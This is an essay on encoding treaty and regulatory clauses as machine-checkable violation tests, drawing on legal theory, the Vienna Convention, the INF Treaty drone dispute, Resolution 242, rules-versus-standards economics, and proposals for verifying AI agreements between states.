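# Translating treaty and regulatory rules into machine-checkable violation criteria

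## What a machine-checkable violation criterion is

A violation criterion is a test for whether a party has broken a treaty or regulation. It takes specified evidence about the party's conduct and returns one of three results: violation, no violation or undetermined. Most treaties and regulations are worded in general terms, and for most of legal history inspectors, diplomats and courts have decided case by case whether a party broke them. A criterion does part of that work in advance. It is machine-checkable when a computer can run it without a person deciding each case. It can be written as code or as instructions for a language model, an AI system that reads and produces text.

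Tax offices have run parts of their rules as software for decades. A newer idea is that rival states might do something similar with a treaty, and much of the current work on it concerns limits on AI. Cankaya expects that checking such an agreement between the United States and China would mean screening millions of pieces of computing work a day (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI). Human inspectors could not read that much, and neither government would want the other's inspectors reading it. The United States has also proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In all these settings, the inspector is the person, institution or AI system that applies the criteria to a party's conduct.

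### From clause to verdict

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule, now a stock example, that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Suppose a town adopts the rule and wants a machine to enforce it. The clause is the wording on the sign. The agreed reading is the meaning that everyone bound by the clause accepts, so far as there is one. In this town, everyone accepts that cars and motorcycles must stay out and that walkers and the mounted police may come in. The council then puts a weighing plate in the gateway and adopts the criterion that anything over 300 kg that crosses the plate is a violation. The weights the plate records are the evidence, and applying the criterion to a weight gives the result.

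Nobody could have derived 300 kg from the word "vehicle". Someone had to choose to measure weight, and someone had to choose the number. Once the plate is working, both choices are hard to see because its verdict looks like a plain finding of fact.

In mathematical terms, if E is the set of all the evidence that might come in, a criterion is a function

c: E → {violation, no violation, undetermined}.

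Because the criterion is a function, the same evidence must always give the same result, whoever runs the test and whoever owns the car. This is a large part of its appeal to parties who distrust each other. The result also can't depend on anything outside the evidence. If the townspeople also agree that an ambulance may enter on an emergency call but not for a picnic, no function of weight can distinguish the two trips, because both put the same load on the plate.

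The third result, undetermined, covers two situations. Evidence may be missing because the plate was out of order, or the evidence may be complete but the agreed reading doesn't settle the case. More evidence would resolve only the first, while the second requires going back to the townspeople to ask. If a criterion can return only violation or no violation, someone has to choose which of the two it returns in these cases, and that choice determines who gets the benefit of the doubt.

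### Errors of meaning and errors of measurement

A police horse and its rider weigh around 600 kg, so the plate marks them as a violation. The criterion is over-inclusive because it marks conduct that the agreed reading permits. It is also under-inclusive, since a motorcycle and its rider pass unmarked at 270 kg although the agreed reading forbids them. Changing the limit cannot correct both errors, because the horse is heavier than the motorcycle and any limit low enough to mark the motorcycle also marks the horse.

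In both cases the plate weighed correctly. These are errors of meaning, in which the criterion departs from the agreed reading. If a worn spring makes the plate register 310 kg for four walkers who together weigh 280 kg, that is an error of measurement. An error is one of meaning if the result would still be wrong with perfect evidence. Let R(x) be the agreed reading's classification of conduct x, and let m(x) be the evidence that a perfect instrument would produce. The criterion c is over-inclusive if, for some x, R(x) is "permitted" and c(m(x)) is "violation". It is under-inclusive if, for some x, R(x) is "forbidden" and c(m(x)) is "no violation". A better instrument brings the real evidence closer to m(x) but does not change c.

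The nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s ran into trouble mostly over measurement. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The negotiators agreed that a ban would cover only the tests, but disagreed over how many inspections would make up for the instruments' limits. The essay treats each side's number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty its government should accept. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests altogether. Measurement error is therefore partly a political matter too, though engineers can reduce it.

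For AI, computing power is a proxy much like the plate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is one of several works that use it this way. It sets thresholds on pre-training compute, the amount of calculation in the main phase of a model's training, and leaves to an appendix the question of how to verify that a developer follows a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). An inspector could count the calculations exactly and still be wrong about the danger. Cankaya is sceptical of compute totals for a related reason. His draft lists rules that rival states might plausibly agree on, including a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns, and he expects that total training compute would be little help in checking whether anyone was following them.

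### Wording that leaves the answer open

So far the townspeople have known what they meant, but the parties to a rule often know this only partly or not at all. This problem takes several forms, which need different fixes.

Ambiguity is the simplest. A term is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings. For example, a duty to file "bimonthly" reports could mean filing twice a month or every two months. Choosing one meaning resolves the ambiguity, but that choice belongs to the parties. If they had privately assumed different meanings, a programmer who chooses without asking them favours one party's reading.

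A vague term, by contrast, has a single meaning but no sharp boundary. In a rule about large data centres, everyone understands the word "large", and some buildings plainly qualify while others plainly do not, but no particular number of megawatts separates the two groups. Setting a numerical threshold removes the vagueness, but the rule then treats nearly identical buildings on either side of the threshold differently.

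Open texture is harder to deal with because it may not be apparent when the rule is written. It is the possibility that any general term will meet cases its drafters did not foresee and its meaning does not settle. Hart, who took the phrase from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, used the park rule to explain it. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates or a child's electric toy car count. *The Concept of Law* (1961) argues that the rule's drafters wanted quiet in the park and had ordinary traffic in mind, and had never weighed that quiet against the pleasure of children with toy cars. When a toy car turns up, someone has to choose between the two, and until then the question has no answer. A longer definition, such as "a wheeled conveyance with a motor", would cover the toy car but still leave later cases, such as a delivery drone, to be decided.

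Hart thought that at least the plain cases could be decided from a rule's wording. Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, doubted even that in his 1958 reply. His example was a working army truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep it out. If Hart is right, a machine can decide the plain cases and pass the rest to people. But if Fuller is right, the machine would need some grasp of the rule's purpose even to tell which cases are plain. Cases like the truck are rare, which suggests that Hart's division of labour would work most of the time, but in arms control a party looking for a loophole has a strong incentive to create them.

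A weighing plate is a dangerous test because it returns a result for the toy car, the drone and the memorial truck, whether or not anyone decided what the result should be. The criterion's author can prevent this only by providing for an "undetermined" result and finding a way to recognise when it applies.

Two more terms describe how much of a rule's content its authors supply. A bright-line rule specifies its content in advance, like a speed limit of 50 km/h. A standard leaves part of its content to whoever applies it, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Economists analyse the choice between them largely as a question of when to pay for working out the details. A bright-line rule is easy to check, but its limit may be badly chosen. A standard cannot become machine-checkable until somebody supplies the missing content or has the machine supply it.

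### When the inspector reports only violations

A human inspector who walks round a factory learns more than whether it complies with the rules. The inspector's report describes rooms and equipment, and a reader in the capital may notice something that the inspector did not think to classify. States and companies dislike this, and designers of verification systems have long looked for ways to reveal only the verdict. Cankaya points to a precedent from nuclear arms control, a system called CIVET, which analyses detector readings from a warhead and gives inspectors only a go or no-go conclusion. An article in Lawfare describes the modern cryptographic version, in which one party runs a program on its own private data and the other sees only the result, with proof that the agreed code ran on the correct data. The proof does not show that the code represents the treaty fairly.

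Two proposals from 2026 apply this idea to AI. In Cankaya's proposal, the verifying state picks random samples from sealed records of a data centre's activity, and software inside the facility checks each sample for compliance. Each side runs the check separately, and the results are released only if they agree. By default, the verifier learns only which records passed as "within-treaty". A failure need reveal only which records look suspicious.

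Cankaya says his design "does not prescribe" the criteria the software uses to decide whether a record is within the treaty. He writes that checking whether a model is on a list of approved models is unambiguous and deterministic, but deciding whether to add a new model to that list, or whether a model's output is evidence of a forbidden use, takes judgement. His sample rules also leave much to be specified. One would require AI systems to keep "monitorable" chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer). His footnote defines the word by three standards, each of which takes judgement to apply: the system cannot do its task without the reasoning, the reasoning accurately reflects the system's goals and actions, and human supervisors can follow it almost in real time.

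The other proposal comes from outside arms control. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a language model that inspects private files and answers an outside party's questions with True, False, Unsure or Error. This improves on a yes-or-no answer because it distinguishes uncertainty from a failed check. The outside party never gets an explanation, partly because one could leak private information. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of about 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, roughly the size of ten letters of text. The full reasoning goes into an encrypted log that only the audited party can open.

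Rowstron tried a prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code implements the system that the paper describes. He reports that the prototype could tell a paper's own code from unrelated code, which is encouraging but does not show that it can judge borderline cases. Reasonable people can differ over how much of a system code must include to count as implementing it, and an answer of True does not show how much the model required. The party asking the questions also defines success, which may suit an audit of private software but in a treaty would let one state write the test for its rival.

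Such a system cannot report conduct that its criteria leave out, and checking more records does not change this. Cankaya gives the standard formula for random sampling. If a share p of the records is in violation and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 clean samples the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 1 per cent, however large the data centre. The formula assumes that a check always finds a violation when there is one. If the criteria recognise only a share q of the conduct that the agreed reading forbids, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − qp)^n. If q is one half, the same 300 clean samples show only that p is below about 2 per cent, with the same confidence. For a kind of conduct that the criteria do not cover at all, q is zero, so the chance of catching it is zero and the message is still "within-treaty",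 no matter how many samples the inspector checks.

One partial remedy is Cankaya's proposal that the data centre's owner keep the records, so that the verifier can recheck old samples with newer software. A cheat would then have to guess what future criteria will cover. This helps against tricks that all the parties would recognise as cheating once they saw them. It is more awkward when the new criteria reflect a new reading of the rule, because conduct that passed under the old reading may then be judged a violation.

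False alarms also do harm. Cankaya notes that a failed check does not reveal its cause, which may be an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that misjudged an edge case. He warns that if the verifier treats every failure as deliberate, false alarms will soon cause the agreement to collapse. He asks for a procedure, agreed in advance, that attributes each failure to technical error or malice. A misjudged edge case does not fit either category well, because the software may have followed its instructions exactly and the party may have acted in good faith on a different reading of the clause.

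### AI agreements at the end of November 2026

No AI agreement in force at the end of November 2026 appears to have had criteria that a machine applies. The nearest thing to a general treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) found in late September that nobody else had. The convention takes effect only after a further three months, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's Secretary General, so it could not have started before January 2027. Once it is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it.

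There was less to encode between the United States and China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the two governments' agreement in September. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that their mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet working by mid-November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The supply chain accord commits ten governments to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but no machine could apply its wording as it stands.

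Later in November the two presidents reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives the US Treasury Secretary's account of it: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". "Major" is vague, and "involved" is a standard that an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in four seconds may or may not meet. There is also no published clause to work from, since no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

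Researchers are further along than governments, but perhaps only slightly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how goals for governing AI could become "concrete, checkable claims", and says that arrangements the US and China could both accept will take further research and testing.

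## Reading the clause as treaty law reads it

Before writing a criterion, an encoder (the person or team that turns a clause into a test) has to find out what the parties agreed. Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* set out a shared method for this. International courts apply these articles as customary law, even to states that never joined the Convention. The United States, for example, never ratified it, but its lawyers argue from the same rules.

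Judges normally apply the method to one disputed phrase, after the dispute has begun and with two teams of lawyers supplying the documents. An encoder must apply it to every phrase before any dispute, often with nobody arguing the other side, and much of the work is collecting documents.

### What to collect under Articles 31 to 33

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, described interpretation as a "single combined operation" with no hierarchy among its elements, according to Gardiner's *Treaty Interpretation* (2015). An encoder can gather material for one element at a time, but the order does not affect how much weight each element has.

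Article 31 begins with the ordinary meaning of the terms, read in good faith. To establish that meaning, the encoder needs the authentic text with all its corrections, and evidence of how people in the field used the words when the parties signed. Copies of a treaty can contain errors. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Article II of the Reagan Library's copy correctly defines the range of intermediate-range missiles as 1,000 to 5,500 km. Article VII of the same copy is missing a digit and gives the range as more than 1,000 km but not more than 500 km, so a program that encoded it would never classify any missile as intermediate-range.

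The context includes the rest of the treaty, with its preamble and annexes. It also includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that one party made and the others accepted as related to the treaty. It can therefore include many documents. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) package contains the treaty, a memorandum of understanding, two protocols, corrigenda, an agreed minute and diplomatic notes.

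An encoder infers a treaty's object and purpose from the preamble, the main obligations and what governments told their parliaments at ratification, because no single document records them. Writing down the inferred purpose is useful because it will influence later choices. The INF Treaty's preamble refers to strategic stability and a lower risk of war, which is compatible with almost any reading of a disputed technical term.

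Article 31(3) adds any later agreement between the parties about interpretation, any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that bind the parties. Gardiner thinks a clear agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, which lawyers call authentic interpretation, will usually be the strongest element. To find such an agreement, an encoder needs the minutes of any treaty commission, exchanges of notes, and a record of who did what and who objected.

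Gardiner describes *Coblentz v Canada*, a case about whether a lump-sum pension payment was exempt from Canadian tax under a 1980 treaty with the United States. The US Treasury had published a technical explanation of the treaty, and Canada's finance department had confirmed that it reflected the negotiators' understandings. A worked example in that explanation effectively settled the question, but tax software written from the treaty's articles alone would not have taken the example into account.

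Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if the parties are shown to have intended one. The first place to look for that intent is the definitions clause, followed by technical annexes and the way the negotiators' own experts used the term. A party that relies on an unusual meaning has to prove that the parties intended it, so an encoder who adopts one should be able to cite the proof.

Article 32 lets an interpreter consult preparatory work, meaning drafts and negotiating records, and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. An interpreter may always use this material to confirm a reading, but may use it to determine one only where the other elements leave the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or lead to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The records may be secret or one-sided, which is partly why the Reagan administration's reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic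 Missile Treaty was so disputed. A program will not detect by itself that its result is absurd, so the encoder has to test a draft criterion on strange cases and check the results.

Finally, many treaties exist in several languages. Under Article 33, each authentic text has equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails, and the terms are presumed to mean the same in all of them. If the texts differ in a way that Articles 31 and 32 do not resolve, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The encoder therefore needs every authentic text and people who can read them, which can be hard to arrange. Gazzini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Article 33.4 VCLT*, cites the trade agreement between the European Union and South Korea, which has 273 articles in 23 equally authentic languages. He also notes that none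 of the arbitrators in *Kiliç v. Turkmenistan* could speak the treaty's authentic languages, and that they relied on unofficial English translations.

Gazzini thinks language models could compare such texts and group the plausible readings, but he would leave the final choice to people. Experiments are needed to show how well models interpret treaties. Gazzini also quotes the British treaty lawyer Ian Sinclair, who held that interpretation does not reduce to propositions "capable of purely automatic application". If Sinclair is right, an encoder can automate only the result of an interpretation.

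### Sorting the terms

With the material in hand, the encoder can sort the terms of a clause by going through five questions for each.

1. Have the parties defined the term? If so, put the definition in its place and sort the words of the definition in turn.
2. Would both parties get the same answer from the same instrument or record? Then the term is measurable, provided that they also agree on the method, the unit and the conditions of measurement.
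3. Does applying the term mean judging degree or quality, as with "adequate" or "reasonable"? Then it is evaluative.
4. Can the same object or act be lawful or unlawful according to what it is for? Then the term is purpose-based, like "for purposes of scientific research", the phrase at the centre of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* judgment.
5. Does the record show that the parties knew they disagreed, and chose the word because each could live with it? Then the term is deliberately open.

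An encoder should check whether the negotiators deliberately left each term open, even a term that looks measurable, because they can hide a disagreement in something as small as a missing "the".

Defined and measurable terms can go into a criterion nearly unchanged. An evaluative or purpose-based term needs either further content from the parties or a person to apply it. A deliberately open term may still have clear cases, but in disputed ones the criterion should return "undetermined" until the parties decide otherwise. As a simple check, each party can classify the clause's terms separately. If one side calls a term measurable and the other calls it evaluative, they have found a dispute before it causes harm.

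### The INF Treaty and armed drones

The INF Treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) looks unusually easy to encode. Article II defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift to stay in the air over "most of its flight path". A GLCM is a ground-launched cruise missile "that is a weapon-delivery vehicle". Article VII supplies tests for weapon delivery and for range. For a type of vehicle x, the definition becomes

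GLCM(x) = unmanned(x) ∧ self-propelled(x) ∧ lift(x) > ½ ∧ ground-launched(x) ∧ weapon-delivery(x),

where ∧ means "and", and lift(x) is the share of the flight path over which x relies on lift. The treaty bans x if GLCM(x) is true and its range lies between 500 and 5,500 km.

In February 2001 the US Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator, a propeller-driven drone that takes off from a runway and normally returns to base. A literal encoding would have handled it as follows.

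| Term | How it sorts | Does an armed Predator fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned, self-propelled | Measurable | Yes |
| Lift over "most" of the path | Measurable, if "most" means more than half | Yes |
| Ground-launched | No definition in the treaty | Yes, if a runway take-off is a launch |
| Weapon-delivery vehicle | Defined by history: flight-tested or deployed for weapon delivery | Yes |
| Range | Defined as the distance flown "until fuel exhaustion" | Yes, at roughly 3,000 km (24 hours at about 135 km/h) |

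The result is a violation. Every unarmed reconnaissance Predator would also have been a violation, because under Article VII, testing one vehicle with weapons makes the rule apply to the whole type.

The encoding would return "no violation" for the larger Reaper drone if it used the manufacturer's advertised endurance of 27 hours. Even at 250 km/h, well below its cruising speed, the drone would cover 6,750 km in that time, which is above the treaty's ceiling. With a full load of weapons, it stays up for roughly half as long, so its range falls back into the banned band. The treaty measures range in the missile's "standard design mode", a phrase that suits a missile with one warhead but does not specify how heavily to load a drone.

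The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) repeats a complaint dating from 2001, that heavy combat drones "fully come under the definition" of a ground-launched cruise missile and can perform missions comparable to those of the banned missiles. The State Department had already answered this complaint in a December 2017 fact sheet, which Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces. The department argued that "missile" in the INF Treaty means a one-way system, whereas Predators and Reapers are two-way and reusable. It added that Russian firms had been developing their own armed drones for years.

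Russia had the stronger literal argument. The definition describes a cruise missile as a "vehicle" and does not require the vehicle to destroy itself. The drafters also exempted interceptor missiles and research boosters, but not drones. The American argument depends on "missile" keeping some of its everyday meaning even after the treaty has defined it. The context gives this some support, since Article VII measures a cruise missile's range to "the point of impact" and a drone that lands has no such point. Overall, the American reading is probably more natural. The remark about Russian drones supports it less than it might seem, because practice counts under Article 31(3) only if it establishes the parties' agreement, and Russia had been objecting since 2001.

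The two governments discussed the matter in the treaty's Special Verification Commission without agreeing on a reading, so the accurate result for a machine to return was "undetermined". Returning "violation" would have meant adopting Moscow's reading, and adding a condition for one-way flight would have meant adopting Washington's.

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, by contrast, was about facts rather than the treaty's meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* quotes the US charge that Russia had a cruise missile that met the treaty's definition and had a banned range. Russia replied that it had never developed or tested the missile for such a range. Better evidence could in principle have resolved the disagreement, but the treaty ended in 2019 amid accusations from both sides, as the Center for Arms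 Control and Non-Proliferation recounts.

### A word whose meaning moved

The agreed reading of a clause can also change after an encoder has captured it correctly. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan river and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". About 150 years later, the two states disagreed over whether Costa Rican boats could carry tourists. In its 2009 Navigational Rights judgment, the International Court of Justice applied the Vienna Convention's rules as customary law because Nicaragua was not a party to the Convention.

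Nicaragua read "objetos" as goods, which would have allowed Costa Rica to transport only merchandise. The Court read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce", partly because both governments had used those English words in translations they gave to President Grover Cleveland when he arbitrated an earlier dispute in the 1880s. Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "comercio" meant trade in goods, not services such as carrying passengers. The Court found that this did not matter, because when parties use a generic term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, and must have known that its meaning was likely to evolve, a court should presume that they intended it to evolve. Commerce therefore included tourism, though it did not include Costa Rican police patrols.

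Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result on tourism for a different reason. He doubted that the word's meaning had evolved in this way and relied instead on practice, because Costa Rican operators had been carrying tourists on the river for years.

If an encoder in 1858 had adopted the criterion that a Costa Rican boat with no merchandise aboard is a violation, that criterion would have been over-inclusive by 2009, although nobody had altered the treaty or the test. In the first section's notation, the agreed reading R(x) becomes R(x, t), where t is the date, and the criterion c stays the same. Neither route gives the date on which the meaning changed, so the encoder cannot program the change in advance. But the encoder can mark the generic terms in any long-lasting agreement and have the parties review them at intervals. "Advanced AI model" would be such a term, while the Court's presumption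 would have much less effect on a limit of 500 km.

### Resolution 242 and the missing "the"

On 22 November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. One of its principles for peace is the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has argued that it need not leave all of the territories because the text doesn't say "the territories". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories", and Arab governments have cited it to argue for full withdrawal. But the French doesn't settle the question, because French has no equally simple way to omit the article.

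The omission was deliberate. In July, a Latin American draft calling for withdrawal from "all the territories" had failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the General Assembly. Before the Council voted in November, India's representative said he understood the British draft to mean total withdrawal. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had sponsored the draft, answered that only the resolution itself would bind the members.

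Resolution 242 is not a treaty, so Articles 31 to 33 do not govern it directly, though the International Court of Justice has accepted that they may offer guidance on Council resolutions. For a treaty, Article 33 would require the interpreter to look for the meaning that best reconciles the two texts. An encoder who worked from only one language would skip this step. A program written from the French would probably report failure if any of the territory were still occupied, while one written from the English might accept a partial withdrawal. Leaving aside the resolution's other conditions, a criterion faithful to both texts would report failure if Israel withdrew from none of the territory, compliance if it withdrew from all of it, and "undetermined" if it withdrew from only part.

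Diplomats call such wording constructive ambiguity, a term they also use for deliberate vagueness. It was useful here. Egypt and Israel both took the resolution as the basis for their 1978 Camp David framework, and Israel later left all of Sinai. The wording has not settled the future of the West Bank or the Golan Heights. A clearer text might have done better, but the July vote suggests that it might not have been adopted.

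### "Super intelligence" in Washington, AI in Beijing

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a smaller example. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a White House fact sheet on their summit described it as a channel for "SI incidents" and announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also reported that the two presidents had agreed to use the term. The Chinese account, which NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* summarises from the state news agency Xinhua, describes an AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had announced a first "dialogue on AI" two days earlier.

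When journalists asked about the difference, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American choice of term and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology evolves, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump had written that Xi seemed to like the new name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

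If "super intelligence" is a new label for AI, the two accounts describe the same channel. Trump's explanation suggests that it is, since he objects that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. But researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost everything, and under that meaning an accident with an ordinary coding agent might not be an SI incident at all. Under Article 31(4), a party that wanted the broader meaning would have to show that both sides intended it. Respecting the other side's vocabulary is weak evidence of that, as are government summaries in general. Gardiner quotes the international lawyer James Crawford as saying of later agreements that "[n]ot every press release is equal to every other press release."

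Two other gaps are larger than the name. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that neither the incidents that would justify using the channel nor the information each side would have to share had been specified. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for "serious" incidents, which adds an evaluative term without defining it.

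Their later understanding on military AI has a similar problem. In the same interview where he spoke of major operations, Bessent also used a broader phrase, "any military decisions that SI makes", as The Straits Times reported. Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, according to the Chinese side's summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An inspector would need different evidence for each of these three versions.

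### Whether deliberate vagueness is a defect

Anyone writing the criterion will be inclined to treat a vague clause as unfinished work, with good reason. A party bound by such a clause can't tell in advance what will count as a breach, and a hostile party can exploit the gap. Someone usually has to fill it eventually, at a cost. *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* (Klabbers, 2025) gives an example from the Energy Charter Treaty. Under Article 45, states apply the treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, so far as this is not "inconsistent with" their own laws. That might excuse a state only if its law forbids provisional application altogether, or it might excuse a state from any obligation that conflicts with any domestic rule. In the litigation over the Russian oil company Yukos, with some 50 billion dollars at stake, different stages of the case produced different readings. The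 Dutch Supreme Court chose the much narrower excuse in 2021.

Klabbers also gives the main reply. He takes his title from the legal scholar Philip Allott, who called treaties "disagreement reduced to writing". Klabbers observes that negotiators may keep their views to themselves for the sake of a compromise, and that this will often look like agreement when it is not. Writing a precise criterion exposes the disagreement.

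A simple model shows when this matters. Let M be the set of readings that the wording allows, and let A and B be the sets of readings that the first and second party could accept. Both can sign if M overlaps with A and with B, since each may hope that its own reading will prevail. A precise criterion embodies one reading r, and both parties can accept it only if r lies in both A and B. If no reading in M does, at least one party would have refused any r the encoder could choose. The encoder's choice then settles, without that party's consent, a point the negotiators left open. Resolution 242 was probably such a case, with one side accepting only total withdrawal and the other only something less.

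Where A and B do overlap, the vagueness is unfinished work, and the encoder can ask the parties to choose. Rejected drafts are the best evidence of whether they overlap, but the kind of disagreement also helps. Klabbers, following the legal theorist Samantha Besson, distinguishes conflicts of interest, which parties can often settle with compensation, from conflicts of principle, where compromise is much harder. Parties could well agree on how many megawatts make a data centre "large", but probably not on whether a machine may decide to kill.

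Automation weakens the case for leaving questions open. Diplomats can avoid a question for decades by not raising it, but an automated inspector may have to process it a hundred times a day and return a result each time. Parties that want such an inspector will have to negotiate the criteria as well as the clause, preferably together. They can encode anything they cannot settle as an open predicate, a condition that a person or a joint body decides. If most of the cases that matter depend on open predicates, the inspector will mostly return "undetermined", and the parties will learn that they agreed on less than they thought.

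## Choosing between a fixed rule and an open standard

Parties who find an open term in their clause can replace it with a fixed rule or keep it as a standard. Suppose two states agree that people must supervise the AI systems in their data centres. A rule might require a qualified operator to review each system's logs at least every 24 hours, while a standard might require "adequate human supervision". A simple program can check the rule from timestamps, but an operator who opens the logs every 23 hours without reading them will pass the check.

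### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually takes more work to create, because its drafters have to decide the content before anyone acts. A standard usually takes more work to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever later judges what they did. The extra drafting work is done once and the saving recurs with each use, so a rule tends to be the better choice when people apply it often.

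Let F be the extra cost of drafting the rule, and s the amount it saves each time someone applies it. After N applications the rule has saved Ns, so it breaks even when

N = F/s.

Suppose the log rule costs 1,000,000 dollars more to negotiate than the phrase "adequate human supervision", and judging adequacy costs 500 dollars more per case than reading timestamps. The rule breaks even after 2,000 cases, which would take 200 days if inspectors handle ten cases a day and 100 years if they inspect 20 sites once a year.

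Kaplow adds that if people can easily learn what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. He also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. A rule can be as complicated as its drafters like, for example by setting different review intervals for different kinds of computing work. Many complaints that rules are crude are really about drafters keeping them short, and software can apply a long rule almost as easily as a short one.

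### What a cheap inspector changes

Suppose a language model can judge adequacy for two dollars a case, while reading timestamps costs almost nothing. The saving s then falls from 500 dollars to two, and the break-even point rises to 500,000 applications. That would favour the standard if the number of cases stayed the same, but a cheap inspector also handles far more cases. At two million a day, which is in line with Cankaya's estimate for an AI agreement, it would reach 500,000 in six hours.

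If v is the number of cases a day, the rule breaks even after F/(sv) days, which is 200 days with human inspectors and a quarter of a day with the machine. On these invented figures, automation strengthens the case for the rule. It would strengthen the case for the standard only if the cost per case fell by a larger factor than the number of cases rose.

Computing may also be the smallest part of s. If one in 10,000 applications of the standard starts a diplomatic dispute that costs 100,000 dollars to resolve, and the rule starts none, avoiding disputes adds ten dollars to s, five times the cost of running the model. But false accusations produced by the rule reduce s, and if they make it negative, the rule will not be worthwhile however often it is applied.

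Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* defends standards on different grounds, arguing that better legal search and prediction reduce their main drawback, which is uncertainty about how they will apply. This only works where there are past decisions to search. A new treaty would have none, and an inspector that reports only verdicts would add few decisions that anyone could learn from.

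### Directives written by machine

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predict that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and a machine would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands and send each person the one that fits the situation. These commands, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives, would be as clear as rules and as well fitted to each case as standards.

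*Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) extends the idea to agreements between parties, which brings it closer to treaties. One example is a merger in which each firm must take certain steps to help close the deal. The firms could list every approved step, but the list would work badly if something unexpected happened. They could promise "reasonable efforts" and let a court fill in the details later. Or they could state their objective of closing the deal if it increases their joint gain, and use software to determine which steps are worth the cost. Car insurers already do something similar on a small scale when they adjust a driver's premium using data from a device in the car.

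The argument depends on both parties sharing an objective. Merging firms can plausibly agree to maximise a joint gain and divide it, but rival states may each care more about restraining the other than about any joint gain. Someone would also have to tell the software how much lost computing to accept for a given gain in safety. If the states could agree on that, they could probably agree on a rule too.

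The software must then predict which action best serves the objective. Casey and Niblett expect data on thousands of earlier transactions to reduce the work of thinking through contingencies, writing them down and bargaining over them. An insurer has plenty of such data, but an agreement on AI would begin with almost none. Its parties would also adapt their conduct to the inspector, so past patterns might not hold.

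The machine also needs to monitor the world and the parties. Drivers accept a tracking device in return for a discount, but the two authors acknowledge that people are more sceptical of ubiquitous monitoring by governments. A treaty makes this harder, because the machine needs information about the context to produce a directive that fits it. Judging what supervision a data centre's work requires reveals much more about the centre than checking timestamps does.

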